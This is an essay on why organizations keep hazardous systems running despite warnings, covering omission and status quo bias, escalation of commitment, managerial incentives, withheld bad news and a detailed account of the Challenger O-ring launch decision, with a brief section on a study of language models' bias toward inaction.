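- If keeping the current state took action and losing it took none, people preferred to lose it.
- If both options took action, people showed no preference for the current state.
- If both options led to something new, people still preferred whichever took no action.

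These results show no separate preference for the current state, but the psychologist Maurice Schweitzer found one even when neither option involved doing nothing.

Baron and Ritov then tested a case that closely resembles a running system. They asked 89 people to imagine taking a cholesterol drug that the pharmacy would keep supplying unless they requested a change. Overall, 44% rated doing nothing above acting, and 22% rated acting higher. When the question made them choose explicitly between staying on the drug and switching, 30% leaned towards staying and 25% towards switching, a difference too small to count as a preference.

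Making people choose removed most of the preference for continuing. A scheduled meeting at which someone must explicitly decide whether to continue or pause a reactor or a training run might have a similar effect.

### Loss aversion, regret and blame

Loss aversion means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine heading a consulting firm and to say how much extra rent they would pay to move to a better-located office, or how much of a rent cut they would need to move out of it. The new landlord would cover the moving costs. Students wanted an average cut of 22% to leave the better office, but would pay only the equivalent of 10% to move into it. Pausing a system means a definite loss of output, while avoiding an accident is a gain that nobody may ever notice, so loss aversion would favour carrying on. Loss aversion cannot explain the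 parents who would accept no vaccine risk, unless they gave no weight to preventing flu deaths.

Another proposed cause is the regret people expect to feel. Baron and Ritov described two investors who end up with the same disappointing result, one by keeping shares and the other by switching. Of 62 students, 68% thought the one who had kept the shares would feel better. In another experiment, however, people's decisions showed a general preference for inaction but their predicted feelings did not, so regret can't fully explain the preference. Jamison and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their moral stories, where participants expected more regret from the person who had stayed silent. Participants may have assumed that someone who actively harms others is not the kind of person who feels sorry.

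Blame is a better-supported explanation for the preference for inaction. Of the 26 students who judged John less harshly for staying silent than for recommending the dressing, and who gave clear answers about causes, 22 said he did more to cause the stomach ache when he recommended it. One participant who read the medical vignette preferred not to treat, even though this was riskier, because with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

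People may also choose inaction because they know that others will judge it less harshly. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this with a game in which one player could take another's money, either by acting or by letting time run out. Players let time run out more often when a third person could punish them. The paper concludes that choosing omissions is a strategy for avoiding condemnation rather than a bias. If this is right, some managers who fail to pause a system have correctly predicted whom others will blame, and teaching them about biases would not help.

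### Whether doing harm really is worse

Spranca and colleagues call the preference a bias because they think acts and omissions with the same intentions and consequences are morally equal. Many philosophers disagree. In an example from Philippa Foot, a rescuer may drive past one person in danger to save five others, but may not run over someone trapped on the road to reach them. One person dies either way, but most people feel that running someone over is worse. A parent who refuses a vaccine might say that it is wrong to kill a healthy child with an injection, even to lower the total risk.

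Spranca and colleagues reply that such cases often differ in other ways, and that philosophers' intuitions may suffer from the same bias. The vaccination studies don't settle the dispute. Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. Baron and Ritov think this made it harder to count vaccine deaths and flu deaths separately, which loss aversion requires. But it also meant that the vaccine would leave no child worse off, which is what someone who objects to doing harm would care about.

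The objection seems weaker than it first appears when the system is hazardous. A company that keeps a machine running through a warning and injures somebody has done harm, even if nobody touched a switch that day. So a manager who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it has an extra reason to pause. The view supports carrying on only when the pause would injure people, for example by cutting power to a hospital. Philosophers disagree about whether withdrawing help in that way counts as doing harm or allowing it.

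### The reversal test

In a 2006 paper, *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias without an experiment. People who think that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, are claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they should explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. In Bostrom and Ord's example, people who oppose raising human intelligence rarely want to lower it.

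An operator could apply the reversal test to a safety setting. Suppose a plant inspects a pipe every 24 months, and its managers reject both 18 months and 30. They would need to explain why 24 is better than either. They may have a good reason, such as that the plant already shuts down for refuelling every 24 months. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and the risks of change can justify the present level. But past practice would justify the interval only if someone originally had a reason for choosing it.

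A pause has no opposite direction, because a system is either on or off. Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, imagines that some outside event has already changed the quantity in question. A rough equivalent for a pause is to ask whether managers would switch the system on if it were off, perhaps because a power cut had stopped it an hour after the warning arrived. The test can reveal an inconsistency between keeping a system running and refusing to restart it, but it cannot show which choice is the mistake. Managers might decide that they were too timid about restarting.

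### When people prefer to act

People do not always prefer inaction. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers dived left or right about 94% of the time. They saved 14% of kicks when they dived left and 13% when they dived right, but 33% when they stayed in the middle. Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal while standing still because diving is the norm.

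The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Goalkeepers stayed in the middle for only about 18 kicks, so the 33% save rate comes from six saves. If they stayed there more often, kickers would stop aiming at the middle.

Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues reported a related reversal in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002). Participants read about football coaches who either changed their team or kept it the same, and then lost. When the team had also lost its previous match, participants expected the coach who had changed nothing to feel more regret.

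The preference for inaction seems to depend on what people regard as the normal response. After an accident, the normal response is to act, so an organization may pause too readily. People don't expect a coach to change a winning team, and an unclear warning after a long run of successes is closer to that case.

### Language models

Organizations can now ask a language model whether to pause a system. In the 2025 paper *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. A follow-up with 474 people confirmed this.

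Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. A manager might ask one of them "Should we pause?" and get a no, then ask "Should we keep running?" and get another no. The researchers compared versions of models and traced both biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The models are more than a year old and much weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold for newer models, but it is a reason to test them with both wordings.

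### From vignettes to organizations

None of these experiments put anyone in charge of a hazardous machine. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have lived with a choice, defended it to colleagues and faced group pressure. This is plausible, but their questionnaires did not test it. Xiao and colleagues advise caution about calling the bias pervasive because they failed to reproduce one result in four. Yeung, Yay and Feldman suggested in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early poster of their meta-analysis, that omission bias may be weaker in people with a high responsibility for those at risk, which would include reactor operators.

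A bias that shifts an even split to 59% to 41% could decide a close case, but it is unlikely by itself to lead an organization to continue despite a strong warning.

The effect of status quo bias on an organization also depends on how the organization makes decisions. Suppose nine managers each have a 59% chance of favouring the current option, which is to keep the system running, and decide independently. A majority will favour keeping it running about 71% of the time, so voting makes the bias larger. If any one of them can order a pause, the system will keep running less than 1% of the time. In this example, the rule about who can stop the system changes the outcome far more than the bias does. Real managers listen to each other and to their boss, so neither figure is a forecast.

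## Incentives and authority inside organizations

An organization can keep a dangerous system running even if everyone in it estimates the risk correctly. The person who decides may have personal reasons to avoid a pause, or the people who know about the danger may have no power to act on it.

### A manager's private threshold

A manager who decides whether to pause a system bears only part of the loss from a pause and part of the harm from a missed fault. Pausing is better for the manager when the probability of a real fault exceeds a private threshold, which equals the manager's personal loss from a pause divided by their personal loss from running the system with a real fault.

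At the company with the 1% threshold, a real fault brings a 1% chance each day of a $50 billion accident. Suppose a day's pause costs the manager in charge the equivalent of $1,000 in lost bonus and standing. If an accident happened, the manager would have a 50% chance of being blamed and losing $2 million in future earnings. Running the system for a day with a real fault therefore costs the manager $10,000 on average (1% × 50% × $2 million), so the manager's own threshold for pausing is a 10% chance that the fault is real ($1,000/$10,000).

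After the alarm, the manager and the engineers agree that the chance of a fault is 3.9%, which is high enough that pausing is better for the company. But a day's pause would cost the manager $1,000, while another day of running would cost the manager $390 on average, so the system keeps running.

The manager bears one five-thousandth of the $5 million cost of a pause but only one fifty-thousandth of the $500 million in expected harm. If the two shares were equal, the private threshold for pausing would be 1%, however small the manager's stakes were beside the company's.

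The manager tends to bear a large share of the cost of a pause because the cost is immediate and falls on whoever ordered the pause, while preventing an accident earns nobody any credit. Praise for catching real faults helps only a little, because most alarms are false. If finding a fault wiped out the manager's $1,000 loss, the private threshold would fall only from 10% to about 9%. Cutting the manager's loss to $100 a day, whatever the inspection finds, would lower the threshold to 1%.

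The manager's share of the harm tends to be small because accidents may come late and many people may share the blame. If there is an even chance that the manager will have moved on before anyone can assign blame, the private threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. If the possible accident were ten times as bad, the company's threshold would fall to 0.1%, but the manager would still pause only above 10%, because the most the manager can lose is a career. The gap between the two thresholds is therefore likely to be widest for the worst disasters.

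These figures are invented, and most managers also want to avoid killing people, which can greatly lower their thresholds. Bad outcomes sometimes damage careers. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2020) found in *Credit and Punishment* that corporate bankers were more likely to leave their jobs after their borrowers ran into trouble, such as a default or bankruptcy. The effect was stronger when the losses were severe or the banker had set loose terms, which suggests that banks punish carelessness and not just bad luck.

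### Escalation of commitment

A manager who approved a system may have a further reason to keep it running, because a pause can look like an admission of error. Persisting with a failing course of action, often by putting more money into it, is called escalation of commitment. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw tested whether responsibility for the original decision causes this escalation.

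Staw asked 240 undergraduates to play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development, while others read that a different officer had already chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the divisions. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated this online with 400 Americans in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025).

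| Average given to the division chosen earlier | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | $13.1 million | $8.4 million |
| Own choice, good results | $9.2 million | $11.5 million |
| Another officer's choice, bad results | $9.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Another officer's choice, good results | $8.4 million | $9.0 million |

In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to a division that they had picked themselves and that had then done badly. In the replication, people again gave more to their own choice than to someone else's, by 0.41 standard deviations overall, compared with 0.49 in the original. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, and the failing division got less than half of the $20 million even when it was their own choice. The replication therefore supports the idea that people favour their own past decisions, but not the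 idea that bad results make them commit more money to those decisions.

Staw interpreted his result as self-justification, in which people put in more money to show themselves or others that they had been right. Part of the responsibility effect could have a simpler explanation. Someone who picked the consumer division presumably thought it had better prospects and may still think so, while someone who read about another officer's choice may never have agreed with it.

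Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the experiment in Polish with 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask people to justify their first choice in writing, which may matter if self-justification is the cause. FORRT's entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in an online register of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022.

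Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news meant a financial loss. However, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in three experiments that people responsible for a failure searched for information no more selectively than people who were not, contrary to a widely cited study from 1987. Responsibility for a decision probably makes people slower to abandon it, but the effect is modest and does not appear reliably.

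Persisting can also bring rewards. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) described a chief executive who learns, with a product 90% developed, that a competitor has launched a better one. Observers credited the executive with more integrity and goodwill for finishing the product than for cutting the company's losses. In a second experiment, with real money, observers entrusted on average 60% of their funds to a player who had chosen to finish the product and 47% to one who had chosen to stop. A manager who expects to lose trust by pausing a system may well be right.

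### Pilots who press on

Aviation researchers use the term plan continuation error for sticking to a plan after conditions have changed enough to make it unsafe. Pilots who make this error usually risk their own lives along with their passengers', so a low personal stake in safety can't be the reason.

Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak of MIT Lincoln Laboratory (1999) studied nearly 2,000 encounters between airliners and thunderstorm cells near Dallas–Fort Worth. Pilots flew through the storm in about two-thirds of them. They were more likely to do so near the airport, after dark, behind another aircraft, or when running more than 15 minutes late.

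The researchers recorded what pilots did but not their reasons. The link between lateness and flying through storms suggests pressure to keep to the schedule. Pilots who followed another aircraft may have been imitating it, but they may also have reasoned soundly, since the crew ahead had just tested the route. Flying through a storm cell isn't always a mistake, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate.

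A simulator study by Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002) examined why pilots fly on into bad weather. Pilots navigating by sight met worsening weather either early or late in a cross-country flight. Those who met it early flew further into it before diverting and gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. If pilots pressed on because of how much they had already put into the trip, those who met the weather late should have flown further. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that the pilots continued at least partly because they misread the weather, rather than because they grew more determined to finish. Simulator pilots face no physical danger, which limits the comparison with real flights, but the result suggests that some failures to stop come from poor diagnosis and can be explained without incentives or a preference for the current plan.

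### Employees who withhold bad news

Managers can weigh a warning only if it reaches them. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue that many organizations develop a shared belief that speaking up about problems is useless or dangerous. They trace this belief to managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, management knows best, and dissent is unhealthy. The paper offers a theory of why silence spreads but does not measure how common it is.

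Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. A sample this small can't show how often people hold back warnings about safety, but their fear is much like the manager's reason for not pausing. Speaking up has immediate drawbacks for the person who does it, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to others.

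Amy Edmondson, who studies teams and organizations, uses the term "psychological safety" for a shared belief that it is safe to take risks with colleagues, such as admitting an error. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors, ask for help and seek feedback. The study measured safety and behavior without changing either, so it can't establish that safety caused the openness. Teams may instead come to feel safe because they already discuss errors without anyone suffering for it.

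In an earlier hospital study by Edmondson, units whose nurses described better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Edmondson thought staff in those units were more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them. A plant with few recorded warnings may therefore be safe, or its staff may not be reporting problems.

### From the signal to the decision

In a small workshop, the person who hears a strange noise can also switch off the machine, but in a large organization, a warning often has to pass through several people to reach someone with the power to stop the system. If three managers in a row each pass on 80% of the warnings they get, only about half reach that person.

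Suppose an engineer sees the alarm, correctly puts the chance of a fault at 3.9%, and says nothing. The director who could order a pause knows that only half of all alarms get through. Having heard nothing, the director correctly puts the chance of a fault at about 0.3%, well below the company's threshold of 1%. Given that information, the director is right to carry on and has no selfish motive for doing so. The company still ought to pause the system, because the engineer's estimate is above the threshold.

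An organization can also miss a warning when different departments hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose the starting chance of a fault is again 0.5%, and two departments each notice an independent oddity that is 1.8 times as likely in a faulty system as in a sound one. Each department correctly puts the chance of a fault at 0.9% and sees no reason to pause. Anyone who knew about both oddities would put it at 1.6%, which is high enough to justify a pause.

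The rules for ordering a pause also determine whose private threshold counts. For example, three managers might all accept that the chance of a fault is 3.9%, but be willing to pause only at 2%, 5% and 10% respectively. The system keeps running if all three must agree, because the most reluctant manager decides, but it stops if any one of them can order a pause.

An organization can avoid most of these losses by letting the people who see the signal stop the system themselves, as some factories do on their production lines. But those people have private thresholds too, and a technician who expects trouble for stopping the system needlessly may act no sooner than the director.

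### Telling incentives from bias

To test whether incentives or bias kept a system running, one would change what the managers stand to lose and keep the evidence the same. For example, the company could credibly promise that nobody will suffer for a needless pause. If managers who had kept the system running at 3.9% now pause it, incentives had been stopping them. If they still keep it running, and would advise a stranger at another company to do the same, bias is more likely.

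Confidential risk estimates would also help distinguish incentives from misjudgment. A manager who is following incentives can privately put the risk at 3.9% and still keep the system running, whereas a private estimate that is far too low for the evidence shows that the manager has misjudged the danger.

Some experiments help separate incentives from bias by changing what a superior can see. If superiors see only the decision, they can infer from an abandoned project that the original choice was poor, so a manager may persist to hide it. That reason to persist disappears if superiors see the same results as the manager. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) report in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* that this difference in information strongly affects whether people escalate. A bias towards one's own past choices should not depend on what the boss can see, so the result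 favours incentives as the explanation.

Dorison and colleagues got a different result in their third experiment, in which 1,589 people made the chief executive's choice themselves. Those who knew that an observer would see their choice were no more likely to persist than those who knew it would stay hidden. The researchers suggest that people may have already internalized how others would judge them. If so, a habit that began as a response to incentives can continue without them, and it will then look just like a bias.

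Studies of real organizations usually can't show whether people persist to justify a past decision to themselves or to protect their reputation. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that banks recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Both explanations predict this result, because new managers have neither a past decision to justify nor a reputation tied to the old loans. Chulkov (2024), in *Turnover by Non-CEO Executives in Top Management Teams and Escalation of Commitment*, likewise lists both as possible links between persistence and departures. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support in a working organization for having one person start a project and another decide later whether to continue it, but their study has the same ambiguity. The arrangement may be useful whichever explanation is right.

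Bad loans can also cause managers to leave, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a departure. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* avoids this problem with a 2025 comparison of India's 27 government-controlled banks, where a fixed retirement age forced 11 to change chief executives during the financial crisis. A known retirement date could also help distinguish concern for reputation from sincere attachment to old decisions. Chief executives protecting their reputations have more reason to hide losses as retirement approaches, since a successor will soon have to deal with them, whereas there is no obvious reason for sincere attachment to change with the date.

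A case study normally covers one group of managers, one warning and one set of stakes, so it can't show what the same people would have done with less to lose. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* describes a California child support computer system that was expected to cost $75.5 million and take three years. Three years later it was unfinished, and the estimated cost had risen to $260 million. The officials may have been attached to their plan, afraid for their jobs, or right to continue because finishing was still worth more than the money left to spend. The rising cost is consistent with all three explanations.

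After an accident, everyone involved has a reason to insist that they thought the system was safe. Some of them will be sincere, because a manager's incentive to avoid a pause can bias them toward believing that the fault is unlikely. Documents written at the time are not always much more reliable, because managers often write them for an audience. The most informative records are private estimates made before the outcome was known, and records showing that someone changed position soon after their personal stakes changed, with no new evidence in between.

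## Challenger: when engineers had to prove the launch unsafe

Each of the space shuttle's two boosters was a steel tube holding solid fuel, built in segments that workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty protected both rings from the heat. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) compare the design to a tall coffee cup made by stacking cups with their bottoms cut out, which leaks at every join unless something seals it.

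The gas pressure at ignition was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts. But the pressure also bent the steel and widened the gap, so the ring had to spring outward within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff and springs outward slowly. If the primary ring sealed late, hot gas could get past it, and by then the secondary ring might also have lost contact with the steel.

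The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that hot gas had destroyed the seals in a joint of the right booster.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint, although Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had calculated that pressure would close it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but the design was not changed. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying the secondary ring as a dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers waived the requirement and continued the flights.

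After most flights, engineers took the recovered boosters apart. Sometimes they found erosion, where gas had burned away part of an O-ring, or blow-by, where gas had leaked past one before it sealed. The Rogers Commission traced how managers accepted the damage each time.

| Flight | Damage | Why managers accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring lost 0.053 inches of its thickness | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty, and nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight |
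| February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas passed the primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring near the nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup lost 0.032 | Managers blamed a weak leak test |

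The 1984 argument left a safety margin of about 5%. A year later, an O-ring eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Managers explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had never sealed. They raised the pressure of the leak test near the nozzle to detect rings that failed to seal, although NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, which could let hot gas reach the rings.

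Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on further launches after the April 1985 damage, then waived it for each of the six flights before *Challenger*. Five days before *Challenger* launched, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed in their tracking system, so the shuttle flew without a recorded waiver. Thiokol had requested the closure while its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that the closure was an error.

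The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this history in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, engineers found something unexpected, analysed it and recorded why the risk was acceptable, and their colleagues then judged the next surprise against that record. Nobody chose to fly with a joint they thought was dangerous. Eventually the booster project stopped reporting erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies between flights did not include it.

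The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which a player might feel safer after each empty chamber. He objected to people lowering their standards because "we got away with it last time". In an appendix to the report, he disputed the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. He argued that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, because the beam was not designed to crack, and the O-rings were likewise not designed to erode.

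Some arithmetic supports Feynman. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure for the National Space Transportation*, an appendix to a 1988 review of shuttle safety, puts the historical failure rate of mature solid rockets at 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a pair. At that risk per flight, the shuttle program would have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a booster failure. Those 24 flights were therefore weak evidence that the boosters were much safer than other solid rockets. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

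### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of a forecast that the temperature in Florida would fall to about 22°F overnight and be about 26°F at the planned launch time. The O-rings on the coldest earlier flight had been at about 53°F. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, the engineers began a telephone conference with NASA managers in Florida and Alabama. The Rogers Commission later reconstructed the call from testimony.

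Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the existing case for flying. At some point that night he also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. He thought only the people with him in Florida had heard the April remark.

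Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the private discussion lasted about 30. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

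Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. Their reasoning relied on the kind of margin Feynman later criticized and on a backup that Marshall had officially stopped counting on three years earlier.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Half an hour later, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings. *Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 the next morning.

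### Proving danger instead of safety

A contractor normally had to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly. Thiokol therefore carried the burden of proof, and doubt about the seals should have stopped the launch. Boisjoly testified that the engineers instead had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" that night. Lund had the same impression: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

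The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait, and they had to meet a very high standard. Nobody on the call had announced either change. Lund, who had spent years having to show Marshall that Thiokol was ready, said he did not realize until several days later that the burden had moved. Kilminster's final recommendation shows how much this mattered, because inconclusive data would have meant not launching if Thiokol had had to prove the boosters safe.

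The engineers were right to worry, but they could not have met the new standard of proving the launch unsafe. When Boisjoly testified that he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, Feynman pointed out that five of the six field joints had held. A proof that the cold would make every joint fail would therefore have been wrong.

Mulloy's complaint about a new launch rule also made waiting look like a departure from existing practice. But flying on schedule was a large change too, because nobody had ever launched a shuttle in such cold. The lack of a rule about joint temperature did not mean that anyone had tested the joint at 30°F and found it safe.

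Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued that the boosters were not qualified for use below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the fuel's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would cool only a few degrees even after several hours in air at 100 below zero.

A similar reversal happened the next morning with another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell was worried that ice from the launch tower might hit the vehicle, though the ice did not cause the accident. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a recommendation to stop. The Commission concluded that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but also that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

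Participants disagreed about whether the burden of proof had moved in the O-ring discussion. Robison and colleagues quote Russell, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy also refused to overrule Thiokol, so the company could still have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. The burden had therefore not formally moved, but Lund believed he needed proof to use his authority to say no, which had much the same effect as moving it.

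### What the temperature data showed

Boisjoly's main evidence was the January 1985 flight, when the rings were at 53°F and thick black soot got past the primary rings. Someone on the call replied that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said the soot on the colder flight had been far worse, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. He had been trying to get more data on the rubber since October.

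The test results were mixed. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F kept its seal as two plates moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. This suggested a strong effect of cold, but also trouble at 75°F, a temperature at which shuttles had flown safely. Mulloy cited other tests in which rings sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint.

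The managers also looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without seal damage.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage in a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

The boosters from one of the 20 warmer flights sank before anyone could inspect them. Of the 23 other flights, 7 had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission divided the flights into warm and cold after seeing the results.

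Damage was more common on cold flights even after the stronger leak test was introduced in the field joints in early 1984. Among the 15 flights from then on, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warmer ones. This comparison matters because every cold flight came after the change, so the stronger test could otherwise have explained the pattern. The National Academies analysis also found a clear effect of temperature on field-joint erosion and no clear effect of test pressure.

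### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argues in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. None of their 13 charts showed temperature and damage together for all the flights. Tufte writes that if they had plotted this, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

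Robison and colleagues, who include Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures of all the earlier flights, although they had tried to get them. They add that Tufte's chart mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures. It also scores every kind of O-ring damage, whereas the engineers specifically feared that the rings would not seal at all, so they focused on the two flights with blow-by and on the colour of the soot, which was jet black after the cold flight and light grey after the warm one.

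The reply makes it hard to blame people who had a few hours to prepare and lacked the data. But Tufte is right that the undamaged flights were the missing evidence. The Commission's count does not depend on Tufte's damage score. It also resolves the objection about the 75°F flight, because that was one of only three damaged flights among 20 warm ones. NASA and Thiokol had a year after the January 1985 flight to make this count, and the Commission criticized both for not doing so.

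Tufte's claim that the chart would have stopped the launch is less certain. All the damaged flights had returned safely, so a manager who trusted the backup ring could have accepted the pattern and launched anyway. But the chart could have stopped the launch without persuading Mulloy if it had given Lund enough confidence to keep opposing the launch.

### How large the risk was

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the estimated joint temperature at launch, and about 2% or more at 60°F.

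The National Academies appendix contains a similar calculation for 31°F:

1. The chance of erosion in any one primary ring is about 95%.
2. Gas had got past 7 of 24 eroded primary rings, so the chance of blow-by after erosion is about 29%.
3. The secondary ring had eroded in 2 of those 7 cases, which again gives about 29%.
4. Nobody knew how likely an eroded secondary ring was to fail.

The first three figures multiply to about 8% for each joint. If the unknown fourth figure is 25%, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is about 11%. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly called it a "jump ball" whether a field joint would hold if its primary ring never sealed. If that means a 50% chance of failure, the risk to the flight is about 22%.

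These estimates are rough. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer, and the 95% in the first step could plausibly be as low as 50%. Even with the fourth figure fixed at 25%, the appendix gives a range of about 1% to 12% for the flight. The true conditions may also have been worse than anyone assumed, since the U.S. House of Representatives (1986) reported that Thiokol later calculated a temperature of 16°F for the joint that failed.

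Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, according to estimates by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. Delay was therefore the better choice if losing the crew and the shuttle was at least nine times as bad as waiting. If waiting cut the risk by only one point, the loss would have to be at least 100 times as bad, which still seems easy to accept when the delay is only a day or so. NASA had postponed the same launch the day before because of crosswinds.

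Even waiting until April would probably have been worth it. The accident stopped shuttle flights for 32 months, so an 11-point increase in the risk of such a stoppage meant losing an average of three and a half months of flying, without counting the seven deaths. A long stoppage after a fatal accident was easy to foresee, although nobody could have known how long it would last.

### Rule-following, pressure and misconduct

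Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. Waivers were an official procedure, the launch rules set no limit on joint temperature, and engineers were expected to support their claims with numbers at readiness reviews. Boisjoly's photographs and his sense that things were getting worse did not meet that expectation. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure had become a normal part of the work and affected what people saw as an acceptable risk, without anyone having to choose the schedule over safety.

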